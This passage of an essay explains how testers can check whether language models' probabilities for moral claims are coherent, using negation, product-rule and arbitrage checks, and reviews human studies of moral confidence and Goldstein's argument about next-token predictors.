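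### Five questions

Suppose a tester asks a model about two moral claims. A is "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong", as before, and B is now "causing animals pain for a minor human benefit is wrong". In five separate conversations, the model gives these probabilities:

- P(A) = 0.7
- P(not-A) = 0.4
- P(B) = 0.6
- P(A and B) = 0.3
- P(A given B) = 0.8

The first two sum to 1.1, so they break the negation rule. The answer for "A and B" must be at least 0.7 + 0.6 – 1 = 0.3 and at most 0.6, so the model's answer of 0.3 is just high enough. But the product rule requires P(A and B) to equal P(A given B) × P(B) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so 0.3 is 0.18 too low.

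A tester who checked only the limits on the conjunction would have missed the second inconsistency. Those limits are often wide, and recent models rarely exceed the upper one. The five models in *OptimismBench* (2026), a study of bias in models' forecasts, rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts on at most 10% of items.

An answer that only just passes can still have a strange implication. If P(A) is 0.7 and P(A and B) is 0.3, the probability of A without B is 0.4, which is also the probability of not-B. These probabilities imply that if causing animals pain for a minor benefit is not wrong, then eating factory-farmed meat is certainly wrong. That seems backwards, since eating the meat should be easier to defend if causing such pain is acceptable.

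The tester could then ask for P(A given not-B). Suppose the model answers 0.55. One of the ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) requires P(A) to equal P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B). Here the sum is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.7, which matches the model's answer for A. Four of the answers now agree with one another and conflict with the 0.3 for "A and B". This is some reason to suspect the 0.3, but not proof, since the model could be wrong about the other four.

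The tester also has to specify the relevant facts. If the tester states in the questions that eating factory-farmed meat causes animals pain for a minor human benefit, then B entails A, so P(A given B) must be 1 and P(A and B) must equal P(B). Without that statement, P(A given B) can be below 1.

### The called-off bet

The mismatch between 0.48 and 0.3 lets a bettor make a sure profit. The model's answer for A given B is its price for a called-off bet like Ruth's conditional ticket, so the buyer pays 80p and gets it back if B is false. Paleka and colleagues treat conditional forecasts the same way. If the condition fails, the question resolves to "None" and neither side gains or loses. To settle such a bet on moral claims, Vallinder's imagined reliable informant would have to reveal whether B is true as well as whether A is true.

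The bettor makes three trades with the model at its own prices. He buys a ticket on "A and B" for 30p, sells a called-off ticket on A for 80p, and sells 0.8 of a ticket on B for 0.8 × 60p = 48p.

| | A and B both true | B true, A false | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "A and B" | +70p | –30p | –30p |
| Sells A, called off if B is false | –20p | +80p | 0 |
| Sells 0.8 of a ticket on B | –32p | –32p | +48p |
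| Total | +18p | +18p | +18p |

This works because the two bets the bettor sells are together equivalent to the one he buys. Suppose someone holds both the called-off ticket and 0.8 of a ticket on B. If B is true, her share of the B ticket pays 80p, which covers the price of the called-off ticket, and the called-off ticket pays £1 if A is also true. If B is false, her share of the B ticket pays nothing and the called-off ticket is refunded. So the pair costs her 48p overall and pays £1 only if both claims are true. The bettor sells this pair for 48p and buys its equivalent for 30p.

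### Scoring the answers

The bettor could double his 18p by doubling every trade, so the raw profit is a poor measure of incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar fix this by limiting his total stake to 1. Number the claims from 1 to n, and let pᵢ be the model's probability for claim i. Let bᵢ be the number of tickets on claim i that the bettor buys, with a negative number if he sells. Finally, let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if claim i is true in possibility j and 0 if it is false. Then:

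arbitrage profit = the maximum over b of the minimum over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ – pᵢ), where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

The sum is the bettor's gain in possibility j, and the minimum is his gain in the worst case. He chooses his bets to make that minimum as large as possible. Two claims, A and B, give four possibilities: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. If we follow Vallinder in representing moral claims as sets of moral theories, each possibility is a group of theories that agree about A and B. A computer can find the best bets with standard linear programming.

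For the pair 0.7 and 0.4, the bettor does best by selling half a ticket on each claim. He receives 35p + 20p = 55p and pays out 50p whichever claim is true. His total stake is 1, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05.

For unconditional claims, this number is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any single answer. The nearest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.4 is 0.65 and 0.35, so each answer has to move by 0.05. The bettor can't guarantee a profit larger than this distance. No set of bets guarantees a profit at the coherent prices, and switching to the model's prices changes his gain by at most 5p per ticket, so he can't guarantee more than 5p per ticket. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof that some set of bets always reaches this limit.

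Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the measure with a model that gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two sum to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does. Ruth made a similar error earlier when she gave 0.3 to "obligatory", 0.3 to "optional" and 0.7 to "permissible". The arbitrage profit from her probabilities is 0.1 / 3, or about 0.033.

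A bet on A given B is called off if B is false, so the score weights an error in P(A given B) by the probability of B. In the table above, the bettor's stakes are 1, 1 and 0.8, so he gains 0.18 / 2.8 = 0.064 per unit of stake. No set of bets on the five answers gains at a higher rate. The coherent answers that correspond to this score are about 0.54 for B, 0.36 for "A and B" and 0.68 for A given B.

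Adding questions never lowers the score, because the bettor can ignore the new ones. Here it rises from 0.05 for the negation pair to 0.064 for all five answers. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions. Longer tests also become hard to compute. Twenty logically independent claims can be true or false in more than a million combinations, and Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. He instead looks for bets on small groups of related claims, although a set of answers can be incoherent even if every small group within it is coherent.

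A tester may also want to penalize errors near certainty more heavily. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to "torturing prisoners for fun is wrong" and 0.11 to its negation. These answers also sum to 1.1 and have an arbitrage profit of 0.05. But the first implies odds of 99 to 1 that such torture is wrong, and the second implies odds of only about 8 to 1. Paleka and colleagues object to measures that treat such a pair like one near the middle of the scale. In their version, the bettor trades with a market maker who changes the price as he buys, and a logarithmic rule sets his reward. For a claim with probability p and a negation with probability q, his guaranteed profit is:

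–2 log(√(p(1 – q)) + √((1 – p)q))

This gives 0.011 for the pair 0.7 and 0.4, and 0.057 for the pair 0.99 and 0.11. Paleka and colleagues count any value of 0.01 or more as a violation, so both pairs fail, but the second pair's value is about five times as large.

### What counts as the negation

All these scores assume the tester knows how the claims are logically related. In forecasting, a tester can write down what would make a claim true. For example, Paleka and colleagues ask whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, and the answer counts as yes only if somebody arrives alive and goes outside on the surface. They also had a language model reject pairs of questions in which the second question's criteria did not negate the first's. For moral claims, nobody can write criteria for "wrong" that everyone accepts, so the tester has to rely on careful wording.

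The easiest mistake is to put "not" in the wrong place. "It is wrong not to eat factory-farmed meat" means that eating it is a duty. A model could give 0.7 to "eating it is wrong" and 0.01 to "not eating it is wrong". These answers total 0.71 and are coherent, because the remaining 0.29 is left for the possibility that eating it is optional.

General claims cause a similar problem. A model might take "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong" to mean that it is always wrong, and "eating factory-farmed meat is not wrong" to mean that it never is. If it is wrong for most people but not for someone with nothing else to eat, both claims are false on these readings. Using claims about one person in one situation avoids this.

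A less obvious mistake is to treat "permissible" as the negation of "wrong". Both may be false if error theory is true. Error theorists think that moral judgments are beliefs about moral properties, such as wrongness, and that these beliefs are all false because there are no such properties. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in error theory might give 0.6 to "eating this meat is wrong" and 0.3 to "eating this meat is permissible". These credences are coherent even though they sum to 0.9. Her credence that eating this meat is not wrong should be 0.4, which includes the 0.1 for error theory because nothing is wrong if error theory is true.

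Some philosophers think that this position contradicts itself. They argue that if "lying is impermissible" is false, then lying is not impermissible, so it must be permissible, which is also a moral claim. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, reply that some communities used to classify objects as spiritually pure or impure, and we can deny that a house is spiritually impure without accepting that it is pure, because we don't believe in spiritual purity. They add that a stone is neither mortal nor immortal. On their view, "lying is not impermissible" merely suggests that lying is permissible, because we normally assume that every act is one or the other. An error theorist can cancel the suggestion by saying that lying is neither.

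Hamer (2026) argues in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory* that error theorists can keep "permissible" and "impermissible" as opposites if they separate two senses of each word. Pouring coffee is permissible in a weak sense, because there is no reason against it. Killing in self-defense is permissible in a strong sense, because self-defense is a reason that justifies what would otherwise be wrong. If there are no moral reasons, every act is weakly permissible and none is strongly permissible. An act is weakly permissible exactly when it is not impermissible in the ordinary, strong sense, so the probability that it is weakly permissible and the probability that it is strongly impermissible must sum to 1, even for someone who takes error theory seriously.

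Hamer's distinction also matters for people who accept morality. There is no moral reason against pouring coffee, but there needn't be a special reason that justifies it either. Someone who understands "permissible" in the strong sense, as requiring such a reason, could therefore give low probabilities to both "pouring coffee is wrong" and "pouring coffee is permissible". Whether or not Hamer is right about error theory, a tester who uses "permissible" should state that it means only "not wrong".

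Even "wrong" and "not wrong" may not be complements. According to another version of error theory, neither is true or false, much as some philosophers say that "the present king of France is bald" is neither true nor false because there is no such king. Streumer and Wodak doubt this version, arguing that "Barack Obama has supernatural powers" seems plainly false and its negation seems true, even though supernatural powers do not exist. The safest complement to use is "It is not true that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong", because it is correct whether the original claim is false or has no truth value.

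The form of the question also matters. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used questions such as "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?", which English speakers can take as a leading question. They also checked whether their results depended on double negatives such as "not contradiction", which a model may misread as the opposite. "Not impermissible" carries the same risk, which is a reason to prefer "wrong" to "impermissible".

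Li and colleagues tested how models classify texts under three labels, exactly one of which applies. Their ten questions would also work well for an act that must be obligatory, optional or wrong. For each status, a tester asks whether the act has it, whether the act does not have it, and whether the act has one of the other two. The tenth question is which status the act has. "Not wrong" and "either obligatory or optional" should have the same probability. If a model gives 0.7 to "wrong", 0.3 to "either obligatory or optional" and 0.4 to "not wrong", the inconsistency probably comes from the word "not". Li and colleagues define the labels in every question and state that exactly one applies. A tester who included that statement in a moral test would be asking the model to set error theory aside.

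### "Given", "if" and "ought"

To find the model's probability for A given B, a tester should ask for its credence in A on the supposition that B is true, not for the probability of the sentence "If B, then A". In elementary logic, that sentence is true whenever B is false or A is true. If P(B) is 0.6 and P(A given B) is 0.8, B is false with probability 0.4 and both claims are true with probability 0.48, so the sentence has probability 0.88. A tester who used 0.88 instead of 0.8 in the product rule would expect P(A and B) to be 0.528 and would wrongly mark the correct answer, 0.48, as an error.

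The difference can be very large when the condition is improbable. Suppose a model assigns 0.01 to "torturing prisoners for fun is permissible". To be coherent, it must assign at least 0.99 to "either torturing prisoners for fun is not permissible or eating vegetables is wrong". Yet its credence that eating vegetables is wrong, given that such torture is permissible, could be close to 0.

No rewording will solve the problem in general. Jeffrey (2004) explains in *Subjective probability* why the bar in P(A | B), which means "given", cannot be a connective, a word like "and" that joins two claims into a third. David Lewis gave a famous argument for this. Suppose there were a claim C whose probability always equaled P(A | B), whatever a coherent person went on to learn. If she learned that A is true, her credence in A given B would become 1, and so would her credence in C. If she learned that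 A is false, both would become 0. Since her present credence in A is 0.7, her present credence in C would be 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7. This contradicts the assumption that it equals P(A | B), which is 0.8.

In ordinary speech, "if" also suggests that the two claims are connected. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, give the example "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". His TV will probably be working if he is wearing socks, but the sentence sounds odd because the socks make no difference. They found that language models' ratings of such sentences, like people's, depend on relevance as well as conditional probability. To ask about conditional probability alone, they split the sentence in two, first "Suppose Mark is wearing socks" and then the outcome to judge. A moral version would be: "Suppose that causing animals pain for a minor human benefit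 is wrong. How probable is it that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong?"

"Ought" adds another ambiguity, because "if" can state the condition of a duty. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to "Sam will eat meat tonight" and 0.9 to "If Sam eats meat tonight, he ought to eat free-range meat". It might give only 0.1 to "Sam ought to eat free-range meat tonight", because it gives a high probability to the claim that he ought to eat no meat. A tester who treats 0.9 as the conditional probability will expect the model to give 0.45 to the claim that Sam will eat meat and ought to eat free-range meat. But that claim can't be more probable than its second part, which has a probability of 0.1. The model's probabilities are consistent, because the 0.9 is for a claim about what Sam ought to do if he is going to eat meat anyway.

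Translating a model's moral reasoning into logic can create contradictions in a similar way. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) compares a model's answers to differently worded prompts about telling the truth. It represents one answer as an unconditional obligation to respect a right to the truth and another as the claim that telling the truth may be obligatory if certain conditions hold, and it counts the two as a clash. But the formulas as written seem compatible, even if both concern the same duty, because if telling the truth is always obligatory, it is obligatory under those conditions too. The answers would conflict if the second meant that telling the truth is obligatory only under those conditions, so a tester should ask the model directly whether it means that.

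### When the answers are ranges

If a model gives ranges instead of exact probabilities, the basic test is whether we can choose one number from each range so that together they are coherent. Dragonevskiy, following the statistician Peter Walley, notes that ranges avoid a sure loss exactly when such a choice exists.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to 0.8 for A and 0.45 to 0.6 for not-A. The second range implies a probability of 0.4 to 0.55 for A, which does not overlap with the first, so the model fails the test. Even at the lowest price in each range, a ticket that pays £1 if A is true and another that pays £1 if A is false would together cost 60p + 45p = £1.05, but only one of them would pay out.

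If the range for not-A were 0.1 to 0.3, the model would pass, because 0.75 for A and 0.25 for not-A both lie within its ranges. A stricter tester could object that the ranges are too wide. The range for not-A implies that A is at least 0.7, and the range for A implies that not-A is at least 0.2. The model should therefore narrow its ranges to 0.7 to 0.8 for A and 0.2 to 0.3 for not-A.

Wide ranges can hide a large violation. Suppose the model in the worked example had widened its answers by 0.1 in each direction, giving 0.5 to 0.7 for B, 0.7 to 0.9 for A given B, and 0.2 to 0.4 for "A and B". It would have passed the product rule, because 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 lies within the range for "A and B". A model that answers "between 0 and 1" to every question passes every check, so a tester should report the width of the ranges along with the result.

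### Passing without moral insight

A model that gives exact numbers can also pass even if its answers contain no information about morality, most simply by answering 0.5 to everything. Paleka and colleagues point out that this satisfies the negation rule, gives paraphrases the same probability, and satisfies the rule that connects P(A) with P(A given B) and P(A given not-B). It also satisfies the limits on a conjunction. But it fails the product rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and it gives "obligatory", "optional" and "wrong" a total of 1.5 instead of 1.

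A slightly more sophisticated model could treat every moral claim as an independent coin toss. It would give 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.25 to "A and B" and 0.5 to A given B, which satisfies the product rule. To detect this, the tester can add the premise that eating factory-farmed meat causes animals pain for a minor human benefit. B now entails A, so the probability of A given B should rise to 1. If the model still answers 0.5, its answers don't reflect the connection between the principle and the case.

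Certainty is harder to detect. Andrews and Sarkar observe that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. A model could likewise be certain of one moral theory, such as simple hedonistic utilitarianism. If it knows the facts and applies the theory correctly, it gives every moral claim a probability of 0 or 1, and questions about logical relations will reveal no incoherence. A nearly certain model also has an advantage, because answers close to 0 or 1 leave little room for violations. Li and colleagues therefore also compared models on questions where the models had given similar probabilities.

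A model's doubt about the facts can hide its moral certainty, so the tester should repeat the questions with the suffering and the benefits fully specified. If many of the answers then move to 0 or 1, the model was uncertain only about the facts.

The tester can then add questions on which serious moral theories disagree, such as the earlier question about the bridge and the trolley. A model that is certain of simple utilitarianism will answer 1 if the push saves more lives and nothing else is at stake. To measure this certainty across many questions, Dragonevskiy uses an informativeness score, 1 – H(p)/H(0.5). H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest at 0.5. The score is 0 for an answer of 0.5, about 0.12 for 0.7, about 0.86 for 0.98, and 1 for either 0 or 1.

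A model's average score is less important than whether its scores vary sensibly between kinds of claim. Dragonevskiy compared questions about the real world with questions about invented people and objects, and one model was more confident about the real ones, as it should have been. A moral version could compare claims that nearly all moral theories accept, such as that torturing prisoners for fun is wrong, with claims on which they disagree. A model that answers 0.5 to everything scores 0 on both kinds of claim, and a model that is certain of one theory scores 1 on both. But this comparison relies on the tester's judgment of which moral questions are open, so it loses some of the neutrality that made the probability axioms attractive.

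## Experiments on people's confidence in moral judgments

Psychologists have tested for decades whether people's probabilities for factual claims follow the probability axioms. On moral questions, they usually ask participants to accept or reject a claim, not to give their confidence in it. *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism* (Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril, 2022) tested whether people's confidence in moral judgments follows the axioms. Cohen et al. knew of no earlier attempt to test this.

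They focused on the third axiom, additivity, because the other two do little more than set a scale from 0 to 1. Additivity also separates beliefs from desires, because the strengths of two conflicting desires, such as the earlier desires to take a job abroad and to stay at home, need not add up to 1. So if confidence in moral judgments adds up as beliefs do, philosophers who identify it with some feature of desire have to explain why. One such philosopher is the non-cognitivist Nicholas Makins, who treats moral uncertainty as ambivalence, a conflict between a person's moral desires. Other non-cognitivists identify moral confidence with confidence in some non-moral claim about the act, so they can expect additivity as easily as cognitivists can.

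### Three experiments with sliders

The first experiment measured how far beliefs and desires depart from additivity. Its 389 participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to travel to India or South America. A participant might see "To what extent do you believe that you will go to India?", or the same question about desire, but never rated both destinations. Participants answered on a slider with no numbers, labeled only "Not at all" at one end and "Very much" at the other. Cohen and colleagues converted the positions to a scale from 0 to 100, averaged the ratings of each option across participants, and measured how far the sum of the two averages was from 100. The sum was significantly further from 100 for desires than for beliefs, and the importance of the dilemma made no detectable difference.

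The second experiment, with 355 participants, added 20 dilemmas that people in a pilot study had classified as moral. In one, refugees from Africa seek to enter the participant's country, which can let them in or send them back. Participants rated how appropriate one of these acts would be. The questions were in Hebrew, and Cohen and colleagues say the word they translate as "appropriate" has a distinctly moral sense. Two other groups rated their beliefs or desires about important non-moral dilemmas.

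| What participants rated | Average distance of the total from 100 | Standard deviation across dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 7.04 | 6.14 |
| Moral judgments | 10.75 | 7.36 |
| Desires | 16.62 | 10.88 |

Moral judgments were significantly closer to additivity than desires were, and did not differ significantly from beliefs. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that moral judgments are as additive as beliefs, because an experiment with about 20 dilemmas of each kind could easily miss a difference of 3.7 points. When Cohen and colleagues tested directly whether moral judgments and beliefs were alike, the data favored neither answer. Their better evidence is that a model on which moral judgments resemble beliefs predicted the data about 9.6 times better than one on which moral judgments resemble desires.

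Chance accounts for some of each distance in the table. About 58 people rated each moral option. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the total would differ from 100 by about 4.5 points on average, even if every participant's two ratings would have added up to 100.

In the third experiment, 717 participants rated beliefs, desires or moral judgments about the same 21 moral dilemmas. Cohen and colleagues expected people to want an outcome roughly as much as they think it right, so they predicted that desires about moral matters would come closer to additivity than desires about holidays. The results matched this prediction, and the average desire for an option was correlated with its average moral rating. Neither was significantly correlated with beliefs about what would happen.

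This successful prediction also suggests another explanation for the second experiment, which compared moral judgments about moral dilemmas with desires about non-moral ones. Some of the gap may come from the dilemmas rather than from the difference between judging and wanting. A person can want to see both India and South America, but anyone who wants a country to let refugees in has a reason not to want it to send them back.

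### Why a total of 100 is not coherence

Although the two acts in each dilemma exclude each other, the claims that each is appropriate may both be true or both be false. Someone who thinks that a country is free either to admit refugees or to turn them away could coherently be certain that each act is appropriate, for a total of 200. Someone who thinks that both acts are wrong, perhaps because the country should find the refugees a safe home elsewhere, could coherently give a total of 0. The axioms require a total of 100 only if participants took the question to be which act is right and assumed that exactly one is. The 10.75 in the table therefore does not measure the kind of incoherence that the negation check tests for.

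The slider may also have measured something other than confidence. "To what extent do you deem it appropriate" could mean "How sure are you that it is right?" or "How good an act is it?" In Michael Smith's terms, the first question is about certainty and the second is about gravity.

Averages can also hide incoherence in individual participants' ratings. Suppose half of the participants would rate both acts at 90 and the other half would rate both at 10. The average for each act would be 50, so the averages would total 100, even though each participant's own ratings would total 180 or 20. Showing each person only one act has the same advantage as asking a language model each question in a new conversation, but it leaves open whether any individual is coherent.

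Even if every individual's moral credences were coherent, we couldn't conclude that they ought to be, because most people might follow a rule that has no authority or break one that does. The experiments are evidence about what kind of attitude a moral judgment is. Showing that incoherent moral credences are irrational still requires an argument such as the Dutch book argument.

### Two options and more than two

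On factual questions, people's probabilities for two options that exclude each other and cover every possibility usually sum to about 1. With three or more such options, they usually sum to more. The best-known explanation is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory*. It treats a probability as the share of the evidence that a person sees for the option in question:

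P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for A seems. With two options, the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the evidence is. With three, a person judges each option against the other two combined, and a combined option tends to get less support than the total its parts would get separately. Suppose "obligatory", "optional" and "wrong" each have a support of 1, but any two of them combined have only 1.5. Each then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4, and the three sum to 1.2. If moral credences work this way, a person could pass every negation check and still fail a check with three options.

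In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the probabilities people gave to two complementary options sometimes summed to more than 1 and sometimes to less. Support theory is therefore too strong in implying that they always sum to exactly 1.

Whether people's confidence adds up also depends on the form of their answers, as Windschitl (2000) showed in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*. He gave 440 students stories in which the evidence was strong for every option or weak for every option. In one story, exactly one of two politicians would win an award. Students who answered in percentages gave the two politicians an average total of 99% when both looked weak and 105% when both looked strong. Other students chose from 11 phrases running from "impossible"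 to "certain", which Windschitl scored from 0 to 10. Their average total rose from 10.3 to 12.4, so they did not fully offset more confidence in one politician with less in the other. With more than two options, the percentages also totaled well over 100%, reaching 115% or 126% for three Senate candidates, depending on the version, and 132% for four suspects.

In a second experiment, Windschitl asked students to choose between two bets. Sally was either a politician or a journalist, and her description fitted both jobs. Pat was either a teacher or a librarian, and his description fitted neither. Half of the students chose between betting that Sally was a politician and betting that Pat was a teacher. The rest chose between betting that Sally was a journalist and betting that Pat was a librarian. If confidence in one job had reduced confidence in the other, about half of the bets should have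 been on Sally, but 70% were. Among students who first gave a probability for each job, 57.5% of the bets were on Sally.

According to Windschitl, asking for a percentage prompts people to divide 100 points between the options, which they wouldn't otherwise do. The slider in the moral experiments had no numbers, so this prompt probably doesn't explain why beliefs there were so close to additive. But his results suggest that moral judgments might not be additive in dilemmas with strong arguments on both sides. Someone who finds the arguments for admitting refugees and for turning them away equally powerful might move the slider well past the middle for whichever option she is asked about.

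*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) offers a rival account that needs no special rule for two options. It supposes that people estimate probabilities correctly by counting relevant cases in memory, except that they misread each case with a small probability d. If the error-free estimate would be P, the average estimate is P + d – 2dP. When d is 0.1, a credence of 0.7 becomes 0.66 and its complement of 0.3 becomes 0.34, so the errors cancel and the total is still 1. Three options that cover every possibility sum to 1 + d, or 1.1, and four sum to 1.2. People presumably don't estimate the probability that an act is wrong by counting remembered cases, but Costello and Watts regard misremembering as only one possible source of noise. If they are right, an average total of 1 is compatible with large random errors in individual answers, which is another reason not to infer coherence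 from averages.

### The conjunction fallacy

Noise is a less convincing explanation of the most famous departure from the axioms. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy. They think people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller.

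Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the conjunction higher. When students chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize, 56% picked the conjunction. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating scale. Random misreading with the same error rate for every claim can't produce the Linda result, because the conjunction would still have the lower average rating. In one group, the conjunction averaged 5.6 out of 9 and "bank teller" averaged 3.5.

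Tversky and Kahneman also gave the conjunction to some people and its parts to others, and the error was about as large as when the same person ranked them all. In that experiment, seeing the claims side by side didn't help people notice the conflict.

How often people make the conjunction error depends heavily on the task. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, cite a rate of 22% when participants estimated how many of 100 people fit each description. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a replication with 1,032 participants, indicates that such questions at most reduce the error. When adults knew how many blue chips each player had and compared one player's chance of drawing a blue chip with the chance that two players would both draw one, only 9% or 29% made the error, depending on the single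 player's odds. There is therefore no single human rate to compare with the rate of at most 10% for language models in *OptimismBench*.

None of these experiments used moral claims, but resemblance could mislead people about morality too. After reading about a farmer who keeps hens in tiny cages, someone might find "the farmer's cages and advertising are both wrong" more plausible than "the farmer's advertising is wrong", because the longer claim fits the story better.

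### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

A coherence test on moral claims is easier to interpret if people can tell moral uncertainty from factual uncertainty. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, Theisen (2024) finds that they can, though imperfectly. He and Markus Germar asked 265 people to describe a moral question they were unsure about and to rate possible reasons for their doubt. The ratings fell into three groups: lack of information, unclear consequences, and uncertainty about the moral question itself. They then gave 402 people scenarios that varied in how certain the facts were and how sharply values conflicted. Uncertain facts mainly affected ratings of factual doubt, and conflicting values mainly affected ratings of moral doubt, but each also had a smaller effect on the other kind of doubt.

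Stating the facts in a question may not remove doubts about them. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* reports that most participants did not treat the outcomes described in moral dilemmas as certain. Participants were also less willing to sacrifice someone when the text said that an outcome "will" happen than when it gave the probability as 100%. A tester who wants to measure only moral uncertainty should therefore give the probability of each outcome as "100%".

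Theisen also asked people what they think they are unsure about when they have a moral doubt. Few thought it was an objective moral fact. In his second study on this question, people took the doubt to be about their own values or their culture's in more than two thirds of cases. The negation rule still applies on this reading, because "this is wrong by my values" and its negation can't both be true, although two people who answer may be talking about different claims. It is less clear that the rule applies if moral uncertainty is ambivalence, which was the most common answer in his first study. Fewer people gave that answer after Theisen drew a sharper contrast between the options.

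People readily place moral claims on a scale of probability. In *Emotions and beliefs about morality can change one another*, Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird (2019) had Italian students rate moral and factual statements on the same five-point scale from "impossible" to "certain", and rate how much they liked each idea. One experiment used matched pairs, such as "Some public and private schools should offer the same opportunities" and the same sentence without "should". They measured the link between the two ratings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if belief and liking rank the statements identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.82 for the moral statements and 0.23 for the factual ones, and the latter was not statistically significant.

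So people use the scale for both kinds of statement, but their moral ratings track their feelings much more closely. The wording may explain part of this, since saying "I love this idea" about what schools should do is close to agreeing with it. Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird reply that someone can believe it is right to pay income tax and still dislike paying it.

They also tried to change moral beliefs. In one experiment, 32 students rated six moral claims, recalled a pleasant or unpleasant personal event related to each claim, and rated it again. After pleasant memories, the average rating rose from 3.16 to 3.51 out of 5, and after unpleasant ones it fell from 3.03 to 2.86. The memories may have changed the ratings by supplying evidence rather than by evoking emotion. The students did not rate the negations of the claims, so the experiment can't show whether they stayed coherent as their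 confidence changed.

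## Theoretical reasons to expect incoherence from language models

A language model is first trained to predict text. At each point in a huge amount of writing, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and training adjusts it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. To produce an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It can pick the most probable token every time (greedy selection) or draw each token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

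A tester can therefore get two kinds of probability from a model. A verbalized probability is one the model states in its answer, such as "70%". A token probability is one it assigns internally to a possible next token, such as 0.7 for "yes" after the question "Is eating factory-farmed meat wrong?" The token probabilities after any one question sum to 1, but nothing in this training directly requires the probabilities from different questions to be consistent with each other.

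### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the probabilities stated by next-word predictors are bound to be incoherent, however large the models become. He relies on four premises:

1. Prediction: a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words.
2. Selection: the model's output depends on those probabilities, through greedy selection or random drawing.
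3. Semantic coherence: in an ideally rational model, the probabilities of answers reflect what the questions mean. For example, "yes" to "Is A true?" is as probable as "no" to "Is A not true?"
4. Uncertainty: when a user asks how likely a claim is, the model spreads its probability over several answers.

In a moral version of his example, a user asks a model how likely it is that helping a terminally ill patient to die is obligatory, that it is optional, and that it is one or the other. The model's answers reflect three hypotheses about the correct probabilities.

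| Model's probability for the hypothesis | Obligatory | Optional | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Every row is coherent. With greedy selection, the model answers 30% for "obligatory" and 40% for "optional", because each of those answers has a probability of 0.4 and the alternatives have 0.3 each. For "either", however, two of the hypotheses agree on 30%, which gives that answer a probability of 0.6. So the model answers 30% when it should answer 70%, the sum of its other two answers. A bettor can sell the model £1 tickets on "obligatory" and "optional" for 30p and 40p, and buy a £1 ticket on "either" from it for 30p. The payouts cancel, so the model loses 40p whatever the truth about the act.

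Goldstein compares the model with a person who is unsure which of the three hypotheses gives the objective chances. She would average the chances, weighting each hypothesis by her confidence in it, and answer 21%, 25% and 46%. These answers are coherent, since 21 + 25 = 46. The model's answers are incoherent because it gives the most probable answer to each question instead of the average.

With greedy selection, the same model would pass every negation check. Any hypothesis that assigns 30% to "obligatory" assigns 70% to "not obligatory", so if 30% is the most probable answer to one question, 70% is the most probable answer to the other. As in support theory, the errors appear only when a tester asks about three or more related claims. Random drawing is worse because the model can also fail negation checks. If it draws its answers about "obligatory" and "not obligatory" separately, they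 sum to 100% only when both come from the same hypothesis, which happens 34% of the time.

A tester can reduce this second problem by asking each question many times and averaging the answers, which brings them close to 21%, 25% and 46%. But averaged answers can still violate the product rule for conditional probabilities. Suppose half of a model's answers reflect a hypothesis on which B has probability 0.8 and A given B has probability 1, and the other half reflect one on which these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5. The average answers are 0.5 for B and 0.75 for A given B, so the product rule requires 0.375 for "A and B", but the average answer for "A and B" is 0.45.

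### How far the argument reaches

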